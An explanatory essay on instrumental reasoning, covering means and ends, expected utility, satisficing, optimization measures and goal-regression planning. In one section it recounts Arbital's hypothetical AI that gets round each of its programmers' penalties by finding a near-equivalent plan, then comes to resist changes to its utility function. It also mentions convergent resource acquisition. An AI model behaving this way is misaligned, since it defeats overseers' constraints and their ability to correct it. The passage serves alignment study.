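# Instrumental plans: how an end selects the actions that serve it

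## Ends, means and plans

Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about which actions to take for the sake of their results. People board buses to get home and take pills to get well, and have little other interest in the bus or the pill. Philosophers ask what instrumental reasoning requires of a person, psychologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists write programs that carry it out.

A woman has no food at home and the nearest shop is 30 km away, so she is thinking of buying a car. She wants the car only because it would take her to the shop, and she wants to go to the shop only so that she can eat. If the shop began delivering, she would have no reason to drive there, and therefore no reason to buy the car.

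Eating is her *end*, or terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake. (One could add that she eats in order not to starve, but the structure would be the same.) Buying the car, driving it and paying at the till are *means*, actions that help to bring the end about. Being at the shop is a *subgoal*, or instrumental goal, a state she tries to reach because it leads towards the end. Owning a car is an earlier subgoal. Arbital's *Instrumental*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), gives a similar chain, in which getting milk requires driving to the store, driving requires being inside the car, and being inside the car requires opening its door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that people often use "means" for a tool or resource, such as the car, whereas philosophers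 usually use it for the actions and intentions that make use of the tool or resource.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, such as buying the car, driving to the shop, buying bread, driving home and eating. If later actions depend on what she observes along the way, such as taking the hill road if the bridge is closed, the plan is a *policy*. An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out after she follows a plan, so it includes both the meal and the money she spent.

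In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) first defines a terminal value as something desirable whatever its further consequences, then gives a counterexample. He wants his sister to survive pneumonia for her own sake, but he would not give her penicillin if her survival would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He therefore has the agent judge the complete outcome, which includes both her recovery and the black hole. Her life keeps its value, but other things in the outcome also count.

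*Instrumental value* is the value a state or action has because of what the agent expects it to lead to. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that such values should not be added together. If someone drives to a shop only to get a meal, adding the values of the car, of arriving at the shop and of the meal counts the meal three times.

### What an end leaves open

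The end "get to the shop" covers every sequence of actions that finishes at the shop. Someone could buy a car and drive there, take the morning bus, borrow a neighbour's van, or walk for six or seven hours. Two of these plans may have almost no bodily movements in common.

Researchers in AI planning, who build programs that find plans, have an exact version of this idea. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau 2025), a set of lecture slides, starts from a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A and a function γ. If the agent can perform action a in state s, γ(s, a) is the resulting state. A plan is a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, and γ(s₀, π) is the state the agent reaches by starting in s₀ and performing them in order. A goal is a set of states, S_g. The plan solves the problem if this last state is in the goal set, γ(s₀, π) ∈ S_g, regardless of anything else about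 the plan. In the woman's case, the goal set for "get to the shop" contains every state in which she is there, whether she is dry or soaked, and with or without a car outside.

In one of Nau's examples, a robot at a loading dock is holding a container that must be moved to the next dock. The only two-action plan that solves the problem is to drive there and put the container down. Two three-action plans also solve it, but each adds a needless drive to another dock at the end. Nau therefore distinguishes several merits a solution can have. It is *minimal* if it stops being a solution whenever any of its actions are removed, *shortest* if no solution has fewer actions, and *optimal* if no solution costs less. For the woman, taking a taxi may be the shortest plan and taking the bus the cheapest, and both can be minimal. Buying a car, polishing it and driving to the shop is not minimal, because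 she could get there without polishing the car. So a plan can achieve its end even if some of its actions are not means to it.

Nau's definitions assume that the result of every action is certain and that only the agent changes the world. The woman cannot assume either, so the useful notion for her is a *plan set*, which contains all the plans available to an agent that bring about a given consequence with at least a stated probability. Suppose that driving would get her to the shop 98 times in 100, the bus 90 times and hitchhiking 40 times. If she requires a probability of at least 0.95, only driving is in the plan set. At 0.85 the set also includes the bus, and at 0.3 it includes hitchhiking as well. The set also depends on the consequence. If the consequence is eating rather than reaching the shop, the set gains asking a neighbour for dinner and loses driving to the shop on a day when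 it is closed.

The psychologist William James described how the pursuit of an end looks from outside, in a passage of his *Principles of Psychology* reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever, although a short detour round the edge would bring them to the metal. If a wall is built between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it. With the lover, James wrote, it is "the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which searches until it finds a way down and round the rim.

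B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour, grouped behaviour by its effect. The psychology text *operant conditioning* explains that a rat pressing a bar with its nose performs the same "operant" as one using its paw. Grouping behaviour this way does not by itself show that the animal has an end, because the classification is the experimenter's and would hold even if the rat had no idea what pressing the bar was good for.

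### What counts as a means

The phrase "leads to" suggests a cause, and many means are causes, as when flicking a switch turns on a light. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often count other things as means too. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, not a cause of it. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending. A vaccination prevents a disease that might have kept a pupil from completing the school year.

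The woman's errand includes all of these relations. Driving causes her to arrive, the first mouthful is part of eating, and filling the tank prevents her from being stranded halfway. Buying the car doesn't move her towards the shop, but it meets a precondition for driving. A definition that admitted only causes would have trouble with the purchase, which is the action that needs explaining. Means can also be uncertain. Applying for a car loan is a means even if the bank may refuse it, because the application has some chance of helping.

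A *necessary* means is one without which the agent cannot reach the end, and a *sufficient* means is one that is enough to reach it. Leaving the house is necessary for the woman to get to the shop, but it is not sufficient. A helicopter flight to the car park would be sufficient, but she could get there in other ways. Buying the car is neither necessary nor sufficient, because she could take the bus, and if she bought the car she would still have to drive it. Many single steps in ordinary plans are also neither. The distinction matters when we ask what having an end commits a person to, because she can refuse one of several ways of getting to the shop and still get there, but not if she refuses the only way.

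On a standard account, which the philosophy lecture notes *Instrumental Action* set out, the agent's intention links an action to its end. Someone wants to fill Zak's glass and believes that pouring will fill it, so they form an intention to pour in order to fill the glass. If that intention causes the pouring, then the purpose of the pouring is to fill the glass. The notes warn that the word "goal" refers to the full glass, a possible state of the world, and not to the intention to fill it, which is a state of the person. Similarly, the woman's end is to eat, not to have the thought of eating.

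Some behaviour that produces a result is habitual rather than goal-directed. *Goal-directed action* depends on the outcome the agent expects and how much the agent now values it, so the behaviour typically changes when that value does. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with *habit*, a response that a familiar situation triggers and that can persist after the agent has stopped wanting the outcome.

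### Consequentialist reasoning and consequentialism

Alignment theorists call choosing actions by their predicted results "consequentialist reasoning". Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes this as an agent doing X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. The article also lists what an observer assumes when predicting such an agent's choice. In the woman's case, the observer assumes that she can forecast what will follow if she buys the car and if she does not, that the forecasts differ (food in one case, an empty kitchen in the other), that she prefers food, and that she then does what she predicts will get it. If any of these assumptions fails, so does the prediction. A woman who did not know that the shop sold food would have the same end but would see no reason to drive there.

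A chess program that searches many moves ahead reasons this way, but only about chess. People make plans whose steps span different fields. In Arbital's example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

Some processes have a similar effect without any forecasting. Roughly speaking, spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, yet natural selection has no model of the future and works only on what reproduced in the past. The same article calls such cases pseudoconsequentialist. When humans began to use birth control, a planner with up-to-date beliefs could have changed course the same day, but natural selection did not adjust at once, because human genes still reflect what led to offspring in earlier environments.

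In what follows, "consequentialist reasoning" means choosing actions by their consequences, and it implies no moral theory. Consequentialism in ethics is a different thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. The entry mentions an absurd version on which any act that adds to the goat population of Texas is right. A rancher who simply wants more goats in Texas, and buys breeding stock to get them, reasons from consequences but need not hold any opinion about what makes acts right. Even someone who rejects the moral view, because she thinks promises bind whatever follows from keeping them, has to reason from consequences to work out which train will get her to a promised meeting on time.

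### From Aristotle to alignment theory

Aristotle held in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about how to achieve their ends and not about the ends themselves. In his example, a doctor takes healing as given and considers how to bring it about, and if there are several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. In modern philosophy, the discussion centres on David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Philosophers now call the view that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality Humean, and the view that there are other kinds as well Kantian. In alignment theory, Yudkowsky's 2007 post restated the distinction between means and ends using a small mathematical model of a decision-maker. Yudkowsky and others apply the distinction to advanced AI systems in the Arbital articles. They argue that some means, such as acquiring computing power or material resources,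 would serve almost any end, so agents with very different ends would choose plans of the same general kind. Alignment theorists call this claim *instrumental convergence*.

This literature addresses two questions that are easily confused. The first is how an end selects actions: how an agent gets from wanting to eat to turning a key in a car door, and how an observer can recognise that it has done so. The second is what a person who has an end ought to do about it. Answering the first does not settle the second, as two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In one, a man wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that he believes contains gin, though it contains petrol. His choice fits his end and his belief, but on some theories he has no reason at all to mix the drink. Better information would correct his choice, but it would not help in the other case, where a madman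 wants to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. He has made no mistake about means, yet most people would deny that he ought to press the button.

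## Comparing whole plans by what they lead to

In the simplest account of how an end selects an action, the agent lists everything she could do, works out what might follow from each item, and takes the one with the best results on average. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* sets this out as a decision procedure with four parts:

- a list of possible actions
- a list of possible outcomes
- a *conditional probability function*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a given action
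- a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, its *utility*, that is higher the more the agent wants that outcome

The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent calculates EU for every action and takes the action with the highest EU. In Yudkowsky's penicillin example, his sister has a 0.9 chance of living if he gives her the drug and a 0.3 chance if he does not. If her survival scores 1 and her death 0, the two expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives her the drug.

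An "action" in this procedure can be a whole plan. The agent then treats buying a car, driving to the shop and bringing food home as a single action, and ignores everything between the first step and the outcome.

Decision theorists disagree about how to read "if the agent takes a given action". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two readings. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, so they give an action credit for good outcomes that it is merely a sign of. Causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. The two readings agree for ordinary errands but differ in *Newcomb's problem*, where someone who predicts choices with 90% accuracy has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected the agent to refuse an open box containing $1,000. Refusing the $1,000 is good evidence that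 the million is there, but accepting it cannot remove the million.

### Four ways to get dinner

Suppose the woman with no food has four plans for this evening. She gives 1,000 points to eating and takes off 1 point for every $10 she spends, and nothing else matters to her. The chances below are her chances of eating, not just of reaching the shop, because it may be closed when she gets there.

| Plan | Cost | Chance of eating | Expected utility |
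|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a car and drive | $3,020 | 95% | 950 − 302 = 648 |
| Take a taxi | $120 | 90% | 900 − 12 = 888 |
| Order a delivery | $30 | 85% | 850 − 3 = 847 |
| Walk | $0 | 20% | 200 |

If she asks only for an 80% chance of eating, her plan set consists of the car, the taxi and the delivery. If she maximises expected utility, she takes the taxi. Buying the car gives her the best chance of a meal and is far better than doing nothing, which scores 0, but it ranks third in expected utility. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with a traveller who could pay $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco. That would help, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400.

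Her choice also depends on how strongly she wants to eat. If eating were worth only 100 points, the delivery would score 82 and the taxi 78, because the taxi's extra five percentage points would no longer be worth $90. The taxi scores higher than the delivery only when eating is worth more than 180 points, and the car scores higher than the taxi only above 5,800. So two people with the same end and the same beliefs can reasonably choose different means.

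A change in the facts can have the same effect. If there are no taxis and nobody delivers, she buys the car, since 648 is more than 200. Now suppose there are taxis but no deliveries, and she needs to shop every week for a year. The car costs $3,000 once and $20 in fuel for each trip, so 52 trips cost $4,040, against $6,240 by taxi. On cost alone, the car becomes cheaper after 30 trips. If each week's food is worth 1,000 points to her, the car scores higher by the sixth trip, because it is also more reliable. Buying the car, which would have wasted money for one dinner, now makes sense even though she wants the same things as before.

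The scores do more than rank the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to give such numbers a meaning. On a scale where a free meal scores 1,000 and no meal at no cost scores 0, eating after spending $3,020 scores 698 for the woman. This means she likes it exactly as much as a gamble with a 69.8% chance of a free meal and otherwise no meal at no cost.

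A ranking of outcomes is not enough to decide what to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the chance of rain is 60%, and a walker would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If these outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they score 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

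Some people's choices fit no set of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem similar to one that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second implies the opposite. One common defence is that these people reasonably dislike the risk of ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. The woman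 might therefore have a case for buying the car if the thought of an empty plate bothers her more than the average reflects.

### The mother who dies for her son

In the four-part procedure, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* compares them to separate data types in a programming language, where supplying one type in place of the other causes an error.

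Yudkowsky uses this distinction against an imaginary philosopher who believes people care only about their own states of mind. The philosopher says that a mother who looks after her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that a mother might push her son out of the path of a truck and die doing it, which would not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it.

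The philosopher has changed the subject. The original claim was about utility: the only features of an outcome that count for the mother are her own states of mind. The reply is about expected utility: pushing her son clear ranked highest among her actions. But an agent who follows this procedure always takes the action that ranks highest, whatever she wants. The reply would be just as true of a mother who cared only about her son's life, so it is no evidence about what this mother cared about. (Whether an observer can fit some utility function to any behaviour whatever is a separate problem.)

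The mistake is older than decision theory. *Psychological Egoism* describes how people move from the truism that everyone acts on their own desires to the conclusion that everyone seeks their own satisfaction. In *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Moran (2025) holds that Bishop Butler's famous argument against this conclusion depends on separating the object of a desire from the person who has it. When a mother wants to save her son, for example, the desire is hers, but its object is his survival.

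A subtler version of the philosopher's view is that, because the mother has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, what she wants may be that thought in her own head. Yudkowsky answers that she uses the thought to choose an outcome in which her son is actually alive.

Egoists do have a reply that doesn't confuse types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, and an egoist who suggests that he could not have lived with himself otherwise. The egoist is claiming that years of guilt would be a worse outcome for the soldier than death. To test this, we would need to know how such a person ranks outcomes in which the facts differ from what they believe. Suppose the mother had to choose between her son living while she wrongly believed him dead, and her son dying while she wrongly believed him safe. If she cared only about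 her peace of mind, she would choose the second. Many parents would presumably choose the first, and expected utility theory can represent that preference because it does not require preferences to be selfish.

Whether the philosopher has made a type error also depends on the version of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage's 1954 theory separates utility from expected utility, but Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory does not. Jeffrey treats both acts and outcomes as propositions, and the desirability of any proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. "She pushes her son clear" then has the same kind of value as "her son lives", so the philosopher has not confused two types. But the pushing still gets its value from the ways it might turn out. The philosopher would have to show that the mother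 ranks those outcomes by how important she feels and not by whether her son survives, and saying that she valued the choice does not show this.

### How small a target an end can be

Four plans are easy to compare, but the woman has many more to choose from. If she can choose among 10 actions at each of six steps, she has 10⁶, or a million, possible sequences, most of them useless, such as opening and closing the fridge six times. If 50 of the million end with her eating, a sequence chosen at random has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success.

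Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) proposes a way to measure how small a target an agent hits. The measure starts with the fraction of all possible states that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it reached. The base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal gives the result in *bits*, and each additional bit means a target half the size. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), also describes a version for plans, which measures how improbable it is that a random plan would have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's.

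If the woman counts all 50 successful sequences as equally good, finding one of them takes log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits. If she wants the cheapest of the 50, she must find one sequence in a million, which takes about 19.9 bits. Her wish to save money, which is not part of her goal of eating, therefore adds more than five bits.

These figures do not depend on how she found the plan, so someone who tried all million sequences would get the same score as someone who thought of the taxi at once. A reader commenting on *Optimization* objected that exhaustive search would usually come out as the best method if nobody counted the resources it used. The post itself suggests dividing the bits by the resources used, and Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation. People do not score a million sequences one by one. In his example, a human planner rejects every sequence that begins with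 shooting her own foot, which for the woman would remove 100,000 sequences at once. Subgoals also shorten the search.

Another objection is that the measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, considers an agent that achieves the second best of three outcomes. This seems a greater achievement if the outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the number of bits is the same. The review tries to fix this by measuring what share of the utility expected by default, counted upwards from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening can make the score as low as one likes, since nearly all the expected utility then comes from avoiding the catastrophe.

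The score also depends on what would have happened without the agent's efforts. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what the million random tries are supposed to be tries at. If the woman lived next door to the shop, perhaps 50,000 of her million sequences would end in a meal, and finding one would take only 4.3 bits, though she would be no worse at planning. The number therefore depends on her kitchen, her street and what someone chose to count as a random sequence, as well as on her. It is useful for showing how few of the possible sequences achieve an end, but it is a poor way to compare the abilities of people in different places.

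### The best plan or one that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences, and can calculate which course of action leads to the outcome he most prefers among those he can reach. Simon doubted that this model described real decisions well. In 1955 he introduced *satisficing*, which *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, without optimising.

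If the woman settles for any plan with at least an 80% chance of success, she can stop at the first one she finds. This saves effort, but which of the three qualifying plans she follows may depend on something trivial. If a car dealer's leaflet is lying on the kitchen table, she may spend $3,020 when $30 would have been enough. She could avoid this by requiring an expected utility of at least 800 points instead, which excludes the car but would not settle whether she takes the taxi or orders the delivery. If she requires a 96% chance of eating, none of the four plans qualifies, and she has to look for more plans or lower her standard.

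Maximising leaves fewer plans open, but it can still leave more than one, because the theory allows any plan that ties for first place. Ties are common, since she can phone for the taxi from the kitchen or the hall and end up with the same meal at the same price. Maximising also selects only from the plans she has thought of. If it never occurs to her to ask a neighbour for dinner, she will choose the taxi even if asking would have been better.

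Small errors can also change a maximiser's choice. If the taxi's chance of success is 85% and not 90%, it scores 838 and the delivery is the better plan. Someone who only wanted an 80% chance would not need to know which figure was right. Comparing plans also takes time. Once the woman has found the delivery service, finding the taxi improves her score by only 41 points, or $410. If looking for it would cost her more than that, she does better to stop searching. But to know this in advance, she would have to estimate what the search might find. That takes another calculation, and at some point she has to stop calculating and choose a plan.

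### Ruling out a plan

Suppose a friend who disapproves of taxis persuades the woman never to take one. Her end and her beliefs about the other plans haven't changed, so she orders a delivery, which scored 847. If the friend rules that out too, the woman buys the car. On a longer list, the next-best plan may be almost identical to the forbidden one. A driver booked through a phone app might charge $125 and give her the same 90% chance, for a score of 887.5. The rule against taxis doesn't exclude this plan, though the friend would probably dislike it just as much.

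Alignment theorists call the plan that replaces a blocked one the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose utility function is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. Once it understands more of the world, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which it administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise all the drugs on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the drugs, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people will take heroin voluntarily. After each correction the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find another option. By the end it can resist further changes to its utility function, and it has noticed that it could alter people's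 brains to produce their own opiates.

The article gives three conditions under which this pattern is expected. First, the AI must choose plans by their consequences, or search in some other way that would favour a similar plan for the same reason. Second, the domain must be too complicated for people to list every plan that closely resembles a forbidden one. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square works almost like it. Third, the programmers must lack an exact statement of what they want. Chess is complicated too, but its programmers can define winning exactly, so they do not have to keep adding exceptions. As evidence from human life, the article cites businesses that respond to a new law by doing something very close to what it prohibits, when they expect no penalty for obeying only its letter.

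In a comment on the article, a reader named Paul accepted most of this argument but doubted that it would matter much. He thought sensible researchers would not try to build a system that maximises something while a list of exceptions rules out the bad solutions, because that approach is hopeless from the start. The article's author replied that the two of them might disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options, and suspected that even designs meant to avoid this would end up doing it. Neither defended the list of exceptions. The argument gives a good reason not to rely on such lists, but whether it applies to a particular AI system depends on how that system selects its actions.

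One can subtract utility for what is wrong with a plan instead of banning the plan. Suppose the friend's real objection is to exhaust fumes, and the woman agrees to take off 5 points for every kilometre that anyone drives on her behalf in a vehicle that burns petrol or diesel, as all those on her list do. The trip to the shop and back is 60 km, so the taxi drops to 588, the driver from the app to 587.5 and the new car to 348. If the delivery van makes a 10 km detour to her house, the delivery drops only to 797, and she chooses it. The penalty is the same whether or not a car is called a taxi. An electric taxi at the same price would keep its 888 points, whereas a ban on taxis would have excluded it even though it produces no exhaust fumes.

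The programmers in Arbital's story also changed a utility function, but they attached their penalties to descriptions of the method, such as "the AI administers heroin", rather than to whatever made the result bad. A penalty also has to be large enough to change which plan scores highest. Without the app, taking 30 points off every taxi ride would leave the taxi at 858, still ahead of the delivery's original 847.

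The woman can only penalize side effects she knows about, and any she leaves out do not count against a plan. A penalty for fumes does not cover noise, or a delivery rider's unpaid overtime. Arbital argues that a full list would be very hard to write for human values in general, since even a simple word like "poisonous" stands for an extremely complicated set of molecules. She also has to put everything on one scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

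Even a correctly set penalty does not rule an outcome out. If nobody delivers, the taxi still scores 588 points against 200 for walking, so the woman takes the taxi and accepts the fumes. That is reasonable for fumes, but a penalty is the wrong tool for an outcome that must never happen, because the agent may choose to accept the penalty. A ban does rule the outcome out, provided it describes the outcome correctly.

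Arbital suggests listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not, and limiting that list to conservative categories of plan. The friend could allow only deliveries and walking. The woman could not then get round the rule by finding a new kind of taxi, but she also could not accept a dinner invitation from her neighbour.

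## Working back from the end to subgoals

Scoring whole plans is easy when there are four of them, but the woman with no food has 10 possible actions at each step. That makes a million sequences of six actions, and each further step multiplies the number by 10. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* warns that this growth makes it impractical to compute decisions by scoring every sequence.

Now suppose she knows that she should have a car after two steps and be at the shop after four. She can look separately for two actions that get her a car, two that take her from there to the shop, and two that lead from the shop to a meal. Each stage has 10 × 10 = 100 possible sequences, so she examines at most 300 instead of 1,000,000. In general, n steps with b options at each give bⁿ sequences, while splitting them into stages of k steps gives (n/k) × bᵏ, which grows only in proportion to n. With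 ten options at each step and two-step stages, a 60-step plan has 3,000 sequences to examine instead of 10⁶⁰.

*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning at several levels of detail can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but only under assumptions that are hard to guarantee in general. The woman has to know the right subgoals. If she has ten candidate pairs and only the last one works, she may examine 3,000 sequences. If no successful plan passes through the states she picked, she will find nothing. Still, there is little alternative for long plans. In *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, Wolfe gives the example of earning a Ph.D., which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key.

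### From the meal back to the car

A planner can find subgoals by starting from the end. Pollock (1998), in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, traces this method back at least to Aristotle. The planner thinks of an action that would achieve the goal in certain circumstances. Those circumstances become a subgoal, and she repeats the process until she reaches a subgoal that is already true.

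To do this, a program needs to know what each action requires and what it changes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a robot planner in which every action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the robot can perform it, an *add list* of facts that it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts that may no longer be true afterwards. The planner assumes that everything else stays the same. An earlier system needed separate statements that objects stay put when the robot moves, and had to use them again after each move. The difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged is known as the *frame problem*.

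The woman's errand might look like this, if the seller brings the car to her door and she eats in the shop's car park:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a car | has money | has a car | nothing |
| Drive to the shop | at home, has a car | at the shop | at home |
| Buy food | at the shop, has money | has food | nothing |
| Eat | has food | fed | has food |

She wants to be fed. Eating would achieve this, and its precondition is having food, so that is the first subgoal. She can get food by buying it, so the next subgoal is to be at the shop with money. Driving gets her to the shop but does not supply money, so before driving she must be at home with both a car and money. She can get the car by buying one, which requires only that she be at home with money, and she already is. She then carries out the steps in the opposite order: buy a car, drive, buy food,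 eat.

Each step replaces a goal with the set of states from which one action reaches it. In the notation introduced earlier, this set contains every state s in which the agent can perform action a and γ(s, a) ∈ S_g. If the goal is a list of facts g, and a adds at least one of them and deletes none, the new list is

(g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

She crosses off the facts the action supplies and writes in the facts it requires. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes a version of this method for a richer logical language. A procedure called *regression* turns any question about a later situation into an equivalent question about the initial one.

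Working backwards saves effort because she never considers actions that supply nothing she needs, such as opening the fridge. She still has choices to make, because a taxi would also get her to the shop, and taking one has its own subgoals.

STRIPS mixes the two directions. It borrows *means-ends analysis* from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1957. A program using this method compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If the action is not yet possible, the program first works on the action's preconditions. Once they hold, it applies the action to its description of the world and compares again.

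Nilsson and Fikes trace an example in which a robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The robot must get B to place k and move C away from c. To push C, it must first go to c. The goal does not specify where C should end up, so the planner leaves the destination blank. The robot can push B only from b, so the planner then fills in b as C's destination. After pushing C there, the robot can push B to k, completing the plan in three actions. If the planner had chosen a destination for C at random, the robot would probably have needed another trip. The planner also generates a useless subgoal of having C at a, where the robot could push it without first going to c. Getting C to a would already require moving C.

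### Facts that every successful plan makes true

"Has a car" is a subgoal only in plans where she drives her own car, but some subgoals belong to every plan. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, call a fact a *landmark* if it is true at some point during every plan that solves the problem. Having food is a landmark for the woman, since she can't eat without it. Being at the shop is a landmark only if nobody delivers and no neighbour will feed her. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) applies the definition to conditions, which can be looser than single facts. "Either she is at the shop or a courier is at her door" could then be a landmark even though neither fact is one on its own.

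Landmarks are safe subgoals in the limited sense that aiming at one can never rule out every solution, because every solution passes through it. But Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as deciding whether a plan exists. Their program therefore finds landmarks approximately. Because a landmark is typically a precondition shared by the actions that could achieve another landmark, the program can work back from the goal.

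The order of subgoals matters as well. In one of their examples, block D is on block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. A planner could put B on D at once and achieve half the goal. But it has to lift D off C before it can move C, and it can't lift D while B is on it, so it would have to take B off again. Clearing C first avoids the wasted work. A method that ordered only the final goals would miss this, because "C is clear" is not one of them.

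Hoffmann and colleagues used the landmarks to give existing planners one small task at a time, and tested the method in eight domains. Two versions of a planner called FF ran consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, while another planner, LPG, improved in about half of the domains. However, the plans were usually slightly longer. The method also assumes that the agent needs to achieve each landmark only once and as early as possible, which is not always true, since the woman, for example, will need food again tomorrow.

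### What a subgoal is worth

In the four-part decision procedure, actions lead straight to outcomes, so there is nothing in between for instrumental value to belong to. It reappears when the agent represents how one event leads to another. The instrumental value of a state is then the expected terminal value from there on:

V(s) = max_π Σₒ P(o | s, π) × U(o)

Here π is a policy the agent could follow from state s, and the formula uses the best one. As before, an outcome includes what has already happened, such as the money she has spent.

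Suppose there are no taxis or deliveries, and the only risk in driving is a 5% chance that the shop is closed. Eating is worth 1,000 points, and the car and fuel cost $3,020, or 302 points. If the price of the food is left out, as it was in the earlier comparison, the states on her route have these values:

- car outside her house: 0.95 × 698 + 0.05 × (−302) = 648
- at the shop, which is open: 698
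- at the shop, which is closed: −302
- food in her hand: 698

The value of the car outside her house depends on things other than the car itself. If the shop burns down overnight, the car is unchanged but no longer helps her to eat. Arbital calls instrumental value a nonlocal property of an event because it depends on the event's real or expected future. Terminal value is usually local, meaning that what has already happened is enough to determine it.

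The values of having the car, reaching the open shop and holding the food are forecasts of the same final score, made at different times. If the woman adds them, she gets 2,044 points, although a successful trip ends with one meal and a score of 698. A trainer who gave an agent a separate reward for each state would make the same mistake of counting one meal more than once.

She can instead add the changes in value. Her position is already worth 648 before she buys the car, because she can buy it. Its value stays at 648 when the car arrives, rises by 50 when she finds the shop open, and does not change when she picks up the food. The changes add up to 50, the difference between her first forecast and her final score. To find what the chance to buy the car is worth, she compares 648 with the 200 she would score by walking, her best plan without the car. If the sale fell through, she would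 therefore lose 448 points.

### When a subgoal can stand in for the end

Subgoals save the woman work because she can aim at "has a car" and forget about food for a while. They wouldn't help if she had to recalculate the rest of the plan for every way of getting a car. According to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, if a state B tends to lead to C however the agent achieved B, she can look for a B that leads to C and then for an action A that leads to B. In terms of probabilities, P(C | B, A) has to be about the same for every A she might use.

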